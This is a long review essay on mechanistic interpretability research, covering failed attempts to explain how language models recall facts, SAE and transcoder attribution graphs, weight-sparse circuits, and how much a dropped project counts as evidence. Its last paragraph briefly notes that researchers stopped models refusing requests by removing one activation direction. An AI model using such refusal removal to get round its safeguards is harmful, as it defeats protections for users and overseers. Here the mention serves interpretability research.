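None of the tests ruled out a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the early layers scramble names while also adding some information about the sport. Nanda and colleagues did not count this as a success, because they could not think of a good way to refute that version.

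The team did find one neuron that was easy to describe. Neuron 6045 in layer 5 tends to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes. In random pairs of one baseball player and one other athlete, it was more active for the baseball player about 89% of the time. Mean-ablating it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplifies a baseball signal from earlier layers. When the team removed that signal from its input, it was still more active for the baseball player in 83% of pairs, so it also seems to contribute something new. On Wikipedia text, however, it responded to the word "External" in "External Links".

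Another experiment seemed to show that this neuron looks up individual players. The team removed everything each athlete's vector shared with the other athletes' vectors, and the neuron still did better than chance, at about 60%. One researcher was excited by this result, but they later realised that noise could explain it, because subtracting 1,500 noisy examples might not completely remove a shared "plays baseball" direction. The team published the experiment anyway and labelled it ambiguous.

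### The argument that there was nothing to find

By then the team could say where the lookup happens and rule out two accounts of it. In the terms of the previous section, the five layers are unexplained components. The fourth post asks whether anyone could have explained them. The Google DeepMind team's answer rests on a distinction between general properties, which many inputs share (such as having the first name George), and specific ones, which pick out a single case (such as being Michael Jordan). They call these macrofeatures and microfeatures. Their argument has four premises:

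1. A circuit explanation divides a computation into steps whose intermediate results mean something relevant to the task.
2. In pure memorisation, earlier examples do not help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. No general property of the input can therefore help to predict the answer, or the network could have generalised from it.
3. The intermediate results can then only be general properties that do not help, or combinations of specific ones, such as "3 for LeBron James, 1 for Aaron Judge, and so on".
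4. Recalling an athlete's sport is close to pure memorisation.

They conclude that the only full explanation of the five layers is the list of athletes and sports itself.

The fourth premise is only roughly true, as the team acknowledges. Some surnames belong to one famous athlete, and a name's cultural origin may hint at the sport. They call such tasks "memorisation with rules of thumb", like forming English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but you have to memorise exceptions like "children". The reduced model's 86% is well above what they thought such clues could achieve, so most of the task still requires memorisation.

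The gap between the third premise and the conclusion is bigger. A neuron that is active only for Michael Jordan represents a specific property and would be easy to understand, and the definition of memorisation doesn't rule it out. Nanda and colleagues instead rejected this possibility because a neuron for each person would be inefficient if the model stores more facts than it has neurons. The argument therefore depends on an empirical claim about how tightly the model packs its facts.

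The first premise also limits the conclusion to one style of explanation. Even if no individual step means anything, the way the steps fit together might have a simple description. For example, each neuron might contribute weak, independent evidence about the sport, which the network then adds up. The team mentions this possibility but had no efficient way to search through such hypotheses, and whenever they refuted one, a similar one remained possible.

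The argument applies only when there is no description shorter than a lookup table. As the team points out, any network restricted to a finite list of inputs is equivalent to a lookup table, but some networks can also be described more briefly. The arithmetic neurons that Nikankin and colleagues studied could be written out as tables of numbers, but "active when the result is between 150 and 180" is much shorter. The argument therefore covers stored facts and the exceptions to rules, but not the rules. MLP circuits also don't always involve huge numbers of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that about 100 MLP neurons were enough for a standard test of subject-verb agreement, which follows a rule.

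The failed search adds only modest support. The team tested two hypotheses, which Nanda said reflected his own intuitions, and studied 1,500 facts in layers with about 50,000 neurons. They stopped after six or seven person-months of full-time work and said they were far from ruling out that an explanation exists. They also trained small networks to memorise random labels and found these networks no easier to interpret, but left those experiments out of the posts.

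More recent work on image classifiers suggests that memorising networks may not store each case separately. In *Memorization in image classification*, Attri and Guth (2026) trained networks on images with random labels. Networks sometimes needed to see each image fewer times when they had more images to memorise, which would be surprising if they added a separate entry for each one. Attri and Guth did not identify the mechanism, but their result is a reason to keep looking for structure in how networks memorise.

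### What the team recommended, and Nanda's later verdict

Nanda and colleagues recommended treating the early layers as a black box. A language model first looks up a vector for each token in a table, and researchers don't generally expect that table to contain an algorithm. In the team's view, the early MLPs act as a similar lookup for names and phrases of several tokens, producing a "multi-token embedding" for each. Researchers could then study what these vectors represent and how later layers use them.

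The fifth post tested a related idea, that early layers process only the most recent tokens. The team removed the earlier text and measured how much the activations changed. Early layers depended less on distant text than later ones did, but even in layer 0 the similarity to the original activations was often below 0.95. The idea is therefore only approximately right, with exceptions including punctuation and words such as "of".

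The team expected SAEs to be of limited help. An SAE might find features for a first name, a surname and a sport, but it would not show how the neurons compute the sport from the names. The team was more enthusiastic about probes, especially ones built from a head's own weights, like their own readout. Such a probe needs no training data and is less likely to pick up a pattern that the model does not use.

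About a year later, Nanda reviewed the project in a comment on the first post. He still thought it had been a good idea to try, but called the results "fairly negative" and this kind of problem "cursed". He favoured other approaches, such as transcoders, and said the project had helped move him away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models. He rated the circuit analysis highly, but thought the work had taken much longer than it should have and that few people had built on it.

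Ameisen and colleagues have since used transcoders to give a more readable account of the same prompt, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". In their attribution graph, early features respond to particular tokens and later ones to more abstract concepts. This does not solve the 2023 problem, because the graph describes the transcoder and does not show how the original neurons look up the fact.

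### A toy model of random facts

An independent researcher who goes by BorisTheBrave tried the problem again, although Nanda had told him, too, that it was cursed. In *My Failed AI Safety Research Projects (Q1/Q2 2025)* (2025), he describes training a small network to memorise a table of random true-or-false facts. The network stored about 2 bits per parameter, which he later learned was a standard result. He could describe what it learned as breaking the table down into simpler matrices, but the details depended on coincidences in the random facts. The statistics of these coincidences might be worth studying, but he did not expect the individual parts to mean anything.

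This supports the team's explanation for networks that are close to full, but it doesn't establish that Pythia's layers are. The athletes alone would not fill them. At 2 bits per weight, the roughly 250 million weights in the five MLPs could hold about 500 million bits, and recording which of three sports 1,500 people play takes about 2,400 bits. Any pressure to pack these facts tightly must come from everything else the layers store.

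### Neurons for single entities

A model with spare capacity might have neurons dedicated to individual well-known people or places. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for such neurons, which they call entity cells. They studied 200 popular entities, including people, places and films, in seven models. For each entity, they used prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump", and recorded every MLP neuron's activation at the end of the name. After adjusting for each neuron's normal range, they scored it by the square of its average activation divided by the standard deviation, which favors neurons that are both strongly and consistently active. They then chose the neuron with the highest score.

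The clearest results came from Qwen2.5-7B, where 99% of the chosen neurons were in the first six of 28 layers. When the team multiplied the activation of the Barack Obama neuron by −3, recall of facts about Obama fell to 0.123 on a scale where 1 is normal, while recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. In a similar test, 131 of the 200 neurons had a substantial effect that was specific to their entity.

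They also tried the reverse, replacing the name in a question with "X", giving X the activations of an average entity, and setting a single neuron to a value typical of the missing entity. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer was among the five most likely next tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they used a different entity's neuron.

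These interventions are stronger than ordinary ablation and patching. Multiplying by −3 removes a neuron's contribution and adds three times its opposite, which could suppress a fact even if other neurons also carry it. In the second experiment, the team chose the strength separately for each entity, up to 200 times the normal distance from the average, and they acknowledge that this may make the results look better. Still, the gap between the right neuron and the wrong one is hard to explain unless the right neuron carries information about its entity.

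Some of these neurons may represent a word rather than an entity. The same neuron ranked first for both names in three pairs that end with the same word: Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, Japan and the Empire of Japan, and Troy and Helen of Troy. But the neuron for Obama also ranked first for most misspellings of his name, and the one for Paris ranked first in several scripts. Single-word place names may also be an easier case than athletes, because the model need not combine a first name with a surname. The neurons passed the specificity test for 56 of 82 places but only 26 of 48 people.

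The results were weaker in other families of models:

| Model | Neurons with an entity-specific effect, of 200 | Of those, enough to restore recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

The last column allows up to five neurons per entity, though in Qwen2.5 one neuron was enough for 74 of the 75 entities. In OLMo, suppressing a neuron also affected the comparison entity, so its neurons may be less specific than the counts suggest. The newer Qwen3-8B gave mixed results.

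Qwen2.5 has specific, readable intermediate results for popular entities, which Nanda and colleagues had not expected because they thought such results would be too inefficient. But an entity cell explains only part of the lookup. It may identify Obama without showing how the model gets from Obama to his wife's name, and Yona and colleagues suggest that the cells give access to distributed circuits.

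Two other studies suggest different answers about how localized factual recall is. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) divided the weights of GPT-2 small into simpler parts and found three in the first MLP that mattered for recalling the sports of Kobe Bryant and Tiger Woods. Suppressing them made the right sport much less likely, but the study tested only these two athletes. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) traced individual facts through language models and found no single layer that retrieves any one of them. Both could be right if an early neuron starts a process that many later layers complete.

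### Building a lookup table by hand

A group at Stanford approached the problem from the other side in late 2025. Instead of explaining an MLP that had learned facts, they worked out how to build one. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, treat a set of facts as a mapping from input vectors (keys) to output vectors (values). For example, the key for France maps to the value for Paris. An MLP g stores the fact that key kᵢ goes with value vᵢ if, for every other value vⱼ,

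⟨g(kᵢ), vᵢ⟩ > ⟨g(kᵢ), vⱼ⟩

The angle brackets denote the dot product, which acts as a score, so the condition is that the right answer has the highest score.

Their MLP works in two stages. An encoder turns each key into a short code, and a decoder expands the code into a vector close enough to the right value for that value to score highest. The code can be short because a random projection keeps the values distinguishable even with only about as many dimensions as the logarithm of the number of facts. For some sets of vectors, the number of parameters needed grows at the slowest rate that information theory allows. It also grows at the same rate as in ordinarily trained MLPs.

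Dugan and colleagues' blog post, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, describes how they got a one-layer transformer to use such an MLP. They removed the residual connections and fixed some of the attention weights so that the transformer could not bypass the MLP or memorise the facts elsewhere. The transformer then recalled over 99% of the facts in an artificial task. When they replaced the MLP with one containing different facts, the transformer gave the new answers without further training.

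The built MLP shows that a network can have unreadable parts and still have an explanation much shorter than its list of facts. The 2023 argument did not distinguish between interpreting the intermediate values and understanding the mechanism. The built MLP's codes can be random, so its intermediate values need not mean anything, just as Nanda and colleagues argued. But its designers can say what each stage does and prove that it works, so the mechanism is completely understood. This does not establish that Pythia uses a similar mechanism. The built MLP does its lookup in a single hidden layer, while Pythia uses five that depend on one another, and the number of parameters two mechanisms need can grow at the same rate with the number of facts even if they work differently.

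A follow-up offers a description that applies to trained networks too. In *MLPs are Hebbians*, Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved that, under a mild mathematical condition, an MLP's output for any input z is exactly a weighted average over the F examples it has stored:

MLP(z) = (1/F) Σᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, z)

Here yᵢ is the output for stored example xᵢ, and K measures how similar xᵢ is to z after the MLP's first stage of processing. Recall works when the contribution from the right example outweighs the interference from all the others. The formula holds whether or not the network is memorising, so it does not by itself explain a particular trained MLP. But it turns a vague question about 50,000 neurons into a more specific one about which names the network treats as similar. Garcia and colleagues also point out that storing facts in individual neurons uses capacity inefficiently. This agrees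 with Nanda and colleagues' objection to a neuron per person, though the inefficiency might still be worthwhile for very common names.

### Which parts of the 2023 conclusion survive

The account of where Pythia looks up an athlete's sport still stands. Later models show a similar pattern in their early layers, though attention may play a larger role. The evidence against single-step detokenization and pure hashing also stands, since none of the later studies retested those hypotheses on Pythia.

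The claim that memorisation leaves no readable intermediate steps is plausible for random facts that a network packs tightly, and the toy model supports it there. The entity cells in Qwen2.5 show that it does not hold for every fact in every language model. The suggestion that the early layers are "just a look-up table with no structure to interpret" is weaker still, because the Stanford work shows that a lookup table inside an MLP can have a structure people can describe, even when its intermediate values are meaningless.

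The advice to study how models represent and use facts, rather than how they look them up, still holds as a judgement about where effort is useful, but it was never a proof that the lookup can't be explained. Yona and colleagues did not include Pythia among their seven models, so the most direct check would be to run their search on Pythia with the original 1,500 athletes. The nine facts about Michael Jordan suggest that this search would find little, because a neuron that represented him should have mattered for all nine.

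## Feature graphs that did not explain the output

Nanda and colleagues had doubted that readable SAE features would show how a model gets from an athlete's name to their sport. David Udell and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to explain single predictions of GPT-2 small on ordinary text as circuits of SAE features. Their project was part of SPAR, which pairs newcomers to AI safety research with mentors. Some features in the resulting graphs made sense, but the connections between them did not explain the prediction.

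Udell found it odd that many researchers thought SAE features were the right units for explaining a model, because the only natural behaviour Udell knew of with a concrete explanation was IOI, which predated SAEs. If the features were the right units, Udell reasoned, someone should have been able to write pseudocode for at least a few of a model's predictions. The team planned either to produce such an explanation or to show how the attempt fails.

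### Scoring features and connections

Udell had already drawn graphs of this kind in *Causal Graphs of GPT-2-Small's Residual Stream*, using an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. In 2024, Samuel Marks and colleagues published a much faster way to approximate the graphs, and the SPAR team replicated their method.

The algorithm works with derivatives. Let L be the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, and let f be the activation of one feature. The feature's node score is

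n = f · ∂L/∂f

A feature's score is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the loss changes as the activation grows. It estimates the feature's contribution to the loss, assuming the effect is proportional to the activation. If a feature has an activation of 4 and each extra unit lowers the loss by 0.1, its score is −0.4.

The edge score from feature i to a later feature j is

e(i→j) = fᵢ · ∂nⱼ/∂fᵢ

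The algorithm keeps the features with the largest scores, positive or negative, at each stage of the model and computes the edges between features at neighbouring stages. The weight of the edge from feature i to feature j estimates how much i contributes to the loss through j.

Some edges then need a correction. Suppose A, B and C are features in three successive layers. A can affect C directly through the residual stream and indirectly by changing B. The derivative of C with respect to A includes both effects, so the team subtracted the effect of the path A→B→C to get the direct edge. The same problem arises inside a layer. If A is in the incoming residual stream, B in the attention output, C in the MLP output and D in the outgoing residual stream, getting the direct edge from A to D requires subtracting the effects of three paths, A→B→D, A→C→D and A→B→C→D.

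As a check, the team ran the algorithm on "Copyright (C", a prompt from Udell's earlier work. That work had found features that persist from layer to layer and look like guesses about the next token, including one for words that begin with C. The new algorithm ranked the C-word feature highest, so the two methods agreed on at least one structure.

### Five prompts

The team then looked at the highest-scoring feature just before the output on each of five prompts. To interpret each feature, they listed the tokens it promoted most on that prompt.

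| Prompt | Model's top prediction | What the top feature promoted |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright (C | ")", 82% | Closing parentheses and forms of "be" |
| The biggest name in basketball is Michael | "Jordan", 81% | Various surnames of people called Michael |
| Make America Great | "Again", 95% | Capitalised transition words |
| To be or not to be, that is the | "question", 6% | "Question" |
| Good morning starshine, the Earth says | "hello", 9% | Code |

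Only the first and fourth features matched the prediction. The team traced the strongest edges back from these two to see what had activated them. The edges into the closing parenthesis feature came from two features whose meaning was unclear and one for casual exclamations. The edges into the "question" feature came from the same exclamation feature, one of the same unclear features, and a third unclear one.

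When Udell and colleagues ablated a persistent feature with a clear meaning, the model's output changed in a sensible way, and the graphs sometimes identified an attention layer that had mattered for the prediction. But the graphs did not explain why the model was writing those features, which is what the team had wanted to know. In the terms used earlier, these are unexplained components. The team did not report how faithful the graphs were, so the result does not show that a faithful circuit was too large to read.

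### Does a bad final feature spoil the graph?

Udell and colleagues argued that each node and edge in an explanatory circuit should add something to the explanation as one traces back from the output. If the nodes closest to the output don't account for the prediction, the earlier nodes can't make up for it.

A prediction usually adds up the effects of many features rather than depending only on the top one. A feature for surnames that follow "Michael" and another for basketball could together pick out "Jordan", though neither would do so alone. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) gives a real example from a one-layer transformer, which has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The top-scoring token is " Mrs" on the direct path from the current token, "ely" on the attention path and "ATION" on the MLP path. The correct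 token, "E", is not top on any path, but it is the only one that scores fairly highly on all three.

The three mismatched features are therefore weak evidence against the graphs. The other two prompts are stronger evidence, because the top feature in each passed the team's test, yet the features behind it explained nothing. A feature for casual exclamations that feeds both ")" and "question" can't explain why the model chose one over the other.

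The scoring may be partly responsible for the shared features. Researchers studying IOI compared each prompt with a matched one, which cancels whatever the two have in common. Marks and colleagues' subject-verb agreement benchmark also uses pairs, such as "The parents" and "The parent". Udell and colleagues' formula has no matched prompt and in effect compares each feature with its own absence. A feature that is active on many kinds of text can therefore score highly even if it is unrelated to the particular answer. The team did not test whether matched prompts would have removed the shared features.

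### Were local approximations to blame?

An SAE approximates what the model represents at one point. From the failure, the team concluded more generally that such local approximations cannot be linked into a full explanation. They contrasted their graphs with Anthropic's account of how Claude adds two-digit numbers, and credited that account's success to the cross-layer transcoder, which approximates several layers at once.

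Five prompts, one small model and one set of SAEs are too little evidence for a claim that broad. The comparison with Anthropic also changes several things at once: the model, the task, the scoring, the method (from SAEs to transcoders) and the number of layers (from one to many). It compares all five of the team's prompts with one of Anthropic's best examples, though Anthropic reported satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

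There is good reason to suspect the SAEs, but it concerns MLPs rather than the number of layers. The algorithm has to differentiate through an MLP's original neurons to connect a feature before the MLP with one after it, and the result depends on the input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one prompt. The measurement doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate it, or whether Polish ones always do. *SCALAR* (2025), which measures how sparse the connections between SAE features are, adds that researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer. A feature in one layer may then be missing from the next, or split into several narrower ones.

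Even transcoders that do not cross layers avoid the first problem. Dunefsky and colleagues used an ordinary transcoder for each MLP in GPT-2 small, the same model that Udell studied. In one test they picked a random feature in layer 8 and tried to work out its meaning from its connections, without looking at any text that activates it. The connections led back to features for semicolons, surnames, years and an opening bracket. The researchers guessed that the feature responds to semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)", and confirmed this by checking the texts that activate it. Here the connections between local approximations explained the activation of one feature, not the model's output.

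Cross-layer transcoders can also reproduce a network's outputs while leaving out a step of its computation. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a test on a small network with two MLP layers, whose weights the researchers set by hand. The network takes four true-or-false inputs and checks whether exactly one of the first two is true and exactly one of the last two is true. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output without activating any features in the second layer, having learned a lookup table from inputs to answers. A per-layer transcoder trained on the same network kept both steps.

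The training objective encourages this shortcut because it penalises active features but adds little further penalty when an active feature writes to more layers. The researchers found signs of the same bias in real models. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, features in the first two layers made almost all of the contribution to the output in cross-layer graphs, whereas in per-layer graphs the contribution was spread fairly evenly across layers.

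The two tools can also give different explanations of the same prediction. The MIT software licence contains the phrase "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". In the per-layer graph for "sell", one group of features promoted forms of that word, another promoted present-tense verbs, and together they determined the prediction. The cross-layer graph had no counterpart to the verb features and suggested that Gemma had only memorised the phrase. When the researchers suppressed the verb features, Gemma switched to "selling", and a similar intervention worked on a licence they had made up. The verb features therefore affect the output, but the researchers say they don't know which graph is closer to what Gemma does.

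Udell and colleagues' result is good evidence that one algorithm, with one set of SAEs, did not explain these predictions, but weak evidence that it failed for lack of cross-layer tools. Running both kinds of transcoder on the same five prompts would be a fairer test.

### A messy account of a known circuit

A method's failure is easier to interpret when the answer is already known. GPT-2 small's year-comparison circuit is a good case because Hanna, Liu and Variengien had described the neurons involved. Given a start year, these neurons lower the scores of earlier years and raise those of later ones.

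The interpretability company Goodfire trained a cross-layer transcoder on the model and looked for the same mechanism. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* reports a partial success. The team drew an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", and took the 16 most influential features for each of the ten most likely answers. They tested these features on about 100 start years, then hand-picked those with especially clear or interesting meanings to report.

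Several features favoured larger numbers, but few compared them with the start year as Hanna's neurons do. The most influential feature for the answer 18 strongly promoted numbers above 60 almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even after a start year of 90. Another had an effect only when the start year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, which is the wrong direction for the task. One unexpected feature promoted even numbers after odd start years, and in ordinary text it responded just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons".

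Goodfire called the result somewhat less clean than the original account. A feature's effects on the year prompts also often did not match the texts that activated it most. The top feature seemed to pick out the largest year in a passage of ordinary text, but showed almost no such comparison in the year prompts. Goodfire could not explain the mismatch, but suggested that measuring a feature's direct effect in isolation may miss its interactions with other features.

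Neurons in the same model give a tidier description, so at least some of the mess came from the transcoder or from how Goodfire used it. Selecting features on a single prompt is one plausible cause, because a feature that matters only for 1711 would rank high on that prompt but low across a hundred. Dunefsky and colleagues used a per-layer transcoder and chose features by how much their activations varied over 100 start years. They found features that respond to a range of years and promote the years after it. A handful of features recovered most of the model's performance, and it took many more neurons to do as well. Because the two studies used different kinds of transcoder and different numbers of prompts to select features, we can't tell which difference explains the results.

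Goodfire also examined only the features at the last token and their direct effects on the answer. It did not interpret the connections between features, the step where Udell and colleagues got stuck. The study is a reason not to judge a method by the features it finds on one prompt, but it can't show that cross-layer connections would have explained Udell's five predictions.

### Going back to neurons

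Researchers turned to SAEs partly because circuits made of neurons seemed far too large. In January 2026, Arora and colleagues showed that much of this apparent size came from how earlier studies measured it.

An MLP computes the activations of its neurons, then mixes them to produce its output. Earlier comparisons had used the coordinates of the mixed output as their "neurons". When Arora and colleagues used the activations before mixing, circuits for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B became about 100 times smaller. They also changed the scoring method. The usual one, integrated gradients, averages derivatives over several steps between two inputs. They replaced it with RelP, which computes the derivative once, on a version of the model in which fixed multipliers replace the nonlinear operations. With both changes, about 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness,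 which matched the SAE circuits.

Earlier claims that neuron circuits are hopelessly large should therefore be rechecked, because the studies behind them may have measured MLP outputs instead of neuron activations. Claims that SAEs made circuits smaller should also be rechecked if they rest on a comparison with MLP outputs. Arora and colleagues point out that recent work on circuits had stopped using neuron activations as a baseline.

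A few hundred neurons can produce the behaviour, but the graph of connections between neurons was too large for anyone to read. The team started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and removed the weakest edges between them. With their best method, the graph still needed about 100,000 edges to reach 80% faithfulness.

Their explanation of a single prediction was easier to follow, but only after they selected a subset of the neurons. They reused the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, which Lindsey and colleagues had studied with a cross-layer transcoder. The algorithm returned 257 neurons, and the team picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin", which matched the groups in the earlier study. Amplifying or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer in five of six cases.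 Suppressing "Texas", for example, made the model name the capital of a different state.

The interventions show that the selected neurons do something close to what their labels suggest, but they don't explain the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and that researchers need better ways to group and describe them. Udell and colleagues judged each graph by its top feature and that feature's strongest inputs, without choosing the most meaningful nodes. The Dallas graph might also have looked worse by that standard.

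### Training a model to be tidy

All of these studies changed the tool used to interpret the model. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI changed the model instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections. SAEs limit how many features are active at once, but not how many connections the features have. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to guarantee that the interactions are sparse as well.

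Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched a sparse model for the smallest circuit that could do it to a given standard with everything else mean-ablated. They did the same for a dense model that was equally good at predicting code. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average.

The team interpreted three circuits by hand, spending roughly a day on each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. An attention head then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

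A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole text, and a high average indicates a nested list. The researchers therefore predicted that a stray opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list twice, and that a very long nested list would dilute the average until the model closed it only once. The full model made both mistakes. The connections in this graph explain the output in the way Udell and colleagues had hoped for.

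The three circuits were favourable cases because the team chose ones that looked simple. In harder tasks, many concepts were still spread over several nodes. Even the bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and it would be hard to pick out the few that matter without knowing the task.

Still, the comparison may help explain earlier failures, because it suggests that ordinary models' circuits are complicated partly because of the way those models use their weights. The tasks and the search method were the same for both models, so the method alone doesn't explain why the dense model's circuits were larger. The tasks didn't require large circuits either, since an equally capable model could do them with small ones. This argument doesn't extend to recalling athletes' sports, because the 20 tasks follow rules and don't depend on stored facts.

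Finding a simple circuit in a sparse model also doesn't show that a dense model contains the same one. To look for a connection, Gao and colleagues trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between them. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in a sparse model and passed the change through the bridges, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect. They describe these results as preliminary. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so this method can't practically be used to build a leading model.

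### Tidiness from the tool

A tool may also make a messy mechanism look simple. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment on three language tasks. On two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model. On the third, a choice between a question mark and a full stop, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller than on the other tasks.

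Drori then had the method search for a circuit that performs a nonsense task, outputting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. It found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". There is no reason for a model to have learned this rule, so the search must have assembled the circuit from parts that normally do other things.

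Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". The search prompts always paired people of opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using the second name to choose the opposite pronoun. Drori ran the search 100 times, and 77 runs met the target. Many of those circuits failed completely when both people had the same gender, though the full model gave the right answer 81% of the time. Some nodes also meant different things in the circuit and in the full model.

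Drori blames the search method rather than the sparse training. Drori also mostly replaced ablated activations with zero, while Gao and colleagues used averages. Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful circuits but would have needed about 100 more nodes for the simple pronoun task. The evidence for the bracket circuit is stronger than for most, since the circuit predicted mistakes that the full model then made. The evidence for the 16-fold difference is weaker, and Drori recommends rechecking it with a search method that rewards faithfulness.

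### Connections that do no useful work

Because of superposition, unrelated features share the same narrow residual stream, which creates accidental connections between them. Turner and colleagues call these connections interference weights. In their one-layer transformer, the strongest direct connection from "IN" to any next token is to "utions". That token never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection makes the prediction worse whenever it affects it.

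The team wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, transcoder features and outputs, which turned a model with 2.9 million parameters into one with about 331 million. They could delete the 70% of connections with the least effect and raise the loss by only about 0.01, from roughly 3.3. The size of a connection was a poor guide to its effect, so a diagram of the largest connections would include many that matter little.

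Deleting them did not make the model readable. In a random sample, about half of all connections were helpful on average. Keeping only those with a statistically clear benefit would still leave tens of millions to interpret in a single-layer model. Turner and colleagues suspect that they described the model in the wrong units, and that a model that looks dense in terms of tokens and features might look sparse in terms of something else, such as languages or parts of speech. They did not find such a description, and even this tiny model may not have a short one.

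## When a dropped project is evidence

Researchers abandon a circuit project when they stop before reaching the explanation they wanted and don't plan to go back to it. Stopping is not a negative result in itself, and whether it suggests that there was no readable circuit to find depends largely on why they stopped. People often treat it as a negative result because they assume that if capable researchers looked for a circuit and gave up, there was probably no readable one.

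Researchers may drop a project because the evidence turned against their hypothesis. Nanda and colleagues gave up on single-step detokenization after three tests went against it, which is evidence about Pythia. Others stop because their tools were inadequate, which is how Udell and colleagues explained their unhelpful SAE graphs, and that is evidence about SAEs. People also run out of time, lack the skill to continue, or find something they would rather work on, and none of these reasons is evidence about the model.

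Most cases mix these reasons. A slow project is easier to leave when another one looks more promising, and a bored researcher may judge middling results harshly.

### What the inference needs

Spelled out, the argument from a dropped project to a missing circuit has four premises:

1. The researchers had the skill to run the search properly and put enough effort into it.
2. Their methods would probably have found a readable circuit if the model had one.
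3. They found none.
4. They stopped for that reason.

A report therefore has to give the effort spent, the methods tried, some evidence that those methods could have succeeded, and the rule or reason for stopping. Most reports cover the first two at least roughly. Evidence that the methods could have succeeded is much rarer, and a small calculation shows how much a dropped project's value as evidence depends on it.

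Let p be the probability, before the search, that a readable circuit exists. Let d be the probability that the search would find the circuit if it did exist, which is the search's power. Assuming the search never reports a circuit that isn't there, the probability after a fruitless search is

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If we start with a 50% probability that a circuit exists, a search that finds nothing lowers it to 17% if the search had an 80% chance of detecting the circuit, but only to 44% if it had a 20% chance.

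The reason for stopping matters too. Suppose half of all projects end early for outside reasons, such as a new job, and we know only that a team dropped its project. Even if a completed search would have had 80% power, the probability that what the team was looking for exists falls only from 50% to 38%.

Researchers can estimate a method's power with a positive control, by running the method on a case where the answer is already known. Goodfire's study of the year-comparison circuit did this and found features that were messier than the known neurons. Getting similarly messy features for an unstudied behaviour therefore doesn't show that the model's own mechanism is messy.

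*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports a harsher control on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the true features, though their reconstructions captured about 71% of the variance in the data. Artificial data may be harder or easier than a language model's activations, so we can't use 7–9% as d in the formula. But the result shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well while missing most of the features a circuit search would need.

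Ten failed searches with the same SAEs are much weaker evidence than ten with different tools, because all ten teams will miss a feature that isn't in the dictionary.

### Tan's six months

In *Why I'm Moving from Mechanistic to Prosaic Interpretability*, Tan (December 2024) explained why he was leaving mechanistic interpretability after six months of work. He began convinced that sparse feature circuits, the SAE-based graphs that Samuel Marks and colleagues introduced, would let people understand language models end to end. At a hackathon, he built a tool for viewing them. Then, in a training programme under Neel Nanda, he and Jacob Drori extended the method with transcoders for the MLPs. Tan saw "signs of life" but thought the results mediocre. His main conclusion was that existing SAEs might not be good enough to reveal anything useful about circuits.

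He also looked for the circuits that make Gemma-2b, a small Google model, refuse requests, and "largely didn't find anything interesting". A footnote may explain why. SAEs trained on the base model, before the extra training that turns it into a chat assistant, had no interesting features for refusal either, and Tan says others have since confirmed that such SAEs miss the direction that represents it. A search that relied on them would have had little chance of success. Other researchers did find something fairly simple, showing that they could stop models refusing by removing a single direction from their activations. That direction isn't a circuit, because it doesn't explain how the model computes it, but it would have been an obvious place to start.

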